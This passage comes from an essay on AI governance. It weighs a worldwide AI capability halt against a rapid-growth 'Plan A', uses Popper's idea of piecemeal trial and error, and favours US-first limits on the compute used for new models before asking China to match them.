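"Scale" can refer to how many people a policy affects or to how many things it changes at once. Popper's point about tracing effects to their causes concerns the second. A worldwide halt would affect an enormous number of people, but it would keep AI's capabilities fixed, and in this respect it is more piecemeal than the race. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never got any better than it is today, it would transform society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. But schools, courts and employers could learn to live with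 one generation of systems, and if something went wrong they would have a fair chance of finding out why.

Plan A would lose that advantage. Jobs, incomes, diplomacy and the size of the economy would all change within the same few years. If people in 2036 were unhappy, nobody could tell whether the dividend, the AI advisers or the loss of work had caused it. The race might be worse still, but a decade of so many simultaneous changes would make it hard to carry out the trial and error that the authors promise Krier. They would do better to drop the rapid growth and keep the ceiling, if the governments involved could accept that. They may be right, though, that a deal with fewer benefits would collapse sooner.

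The order of the steps could reduce the problem of scale. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This fits Etzioni's advice to take cheap and reversible steps first, and it would be the kind of small trial Popper wanted. Congress could limit the share of computing power that companies spend on new models, see whether the auditors could enforce the limit, and repeal it if they couldn't. Chinese officials could watch the results before risking anything themselves. But if Amodei is right about how soon swarms of AI agents could become dangerous, a year-long trial in one country might finish too late.
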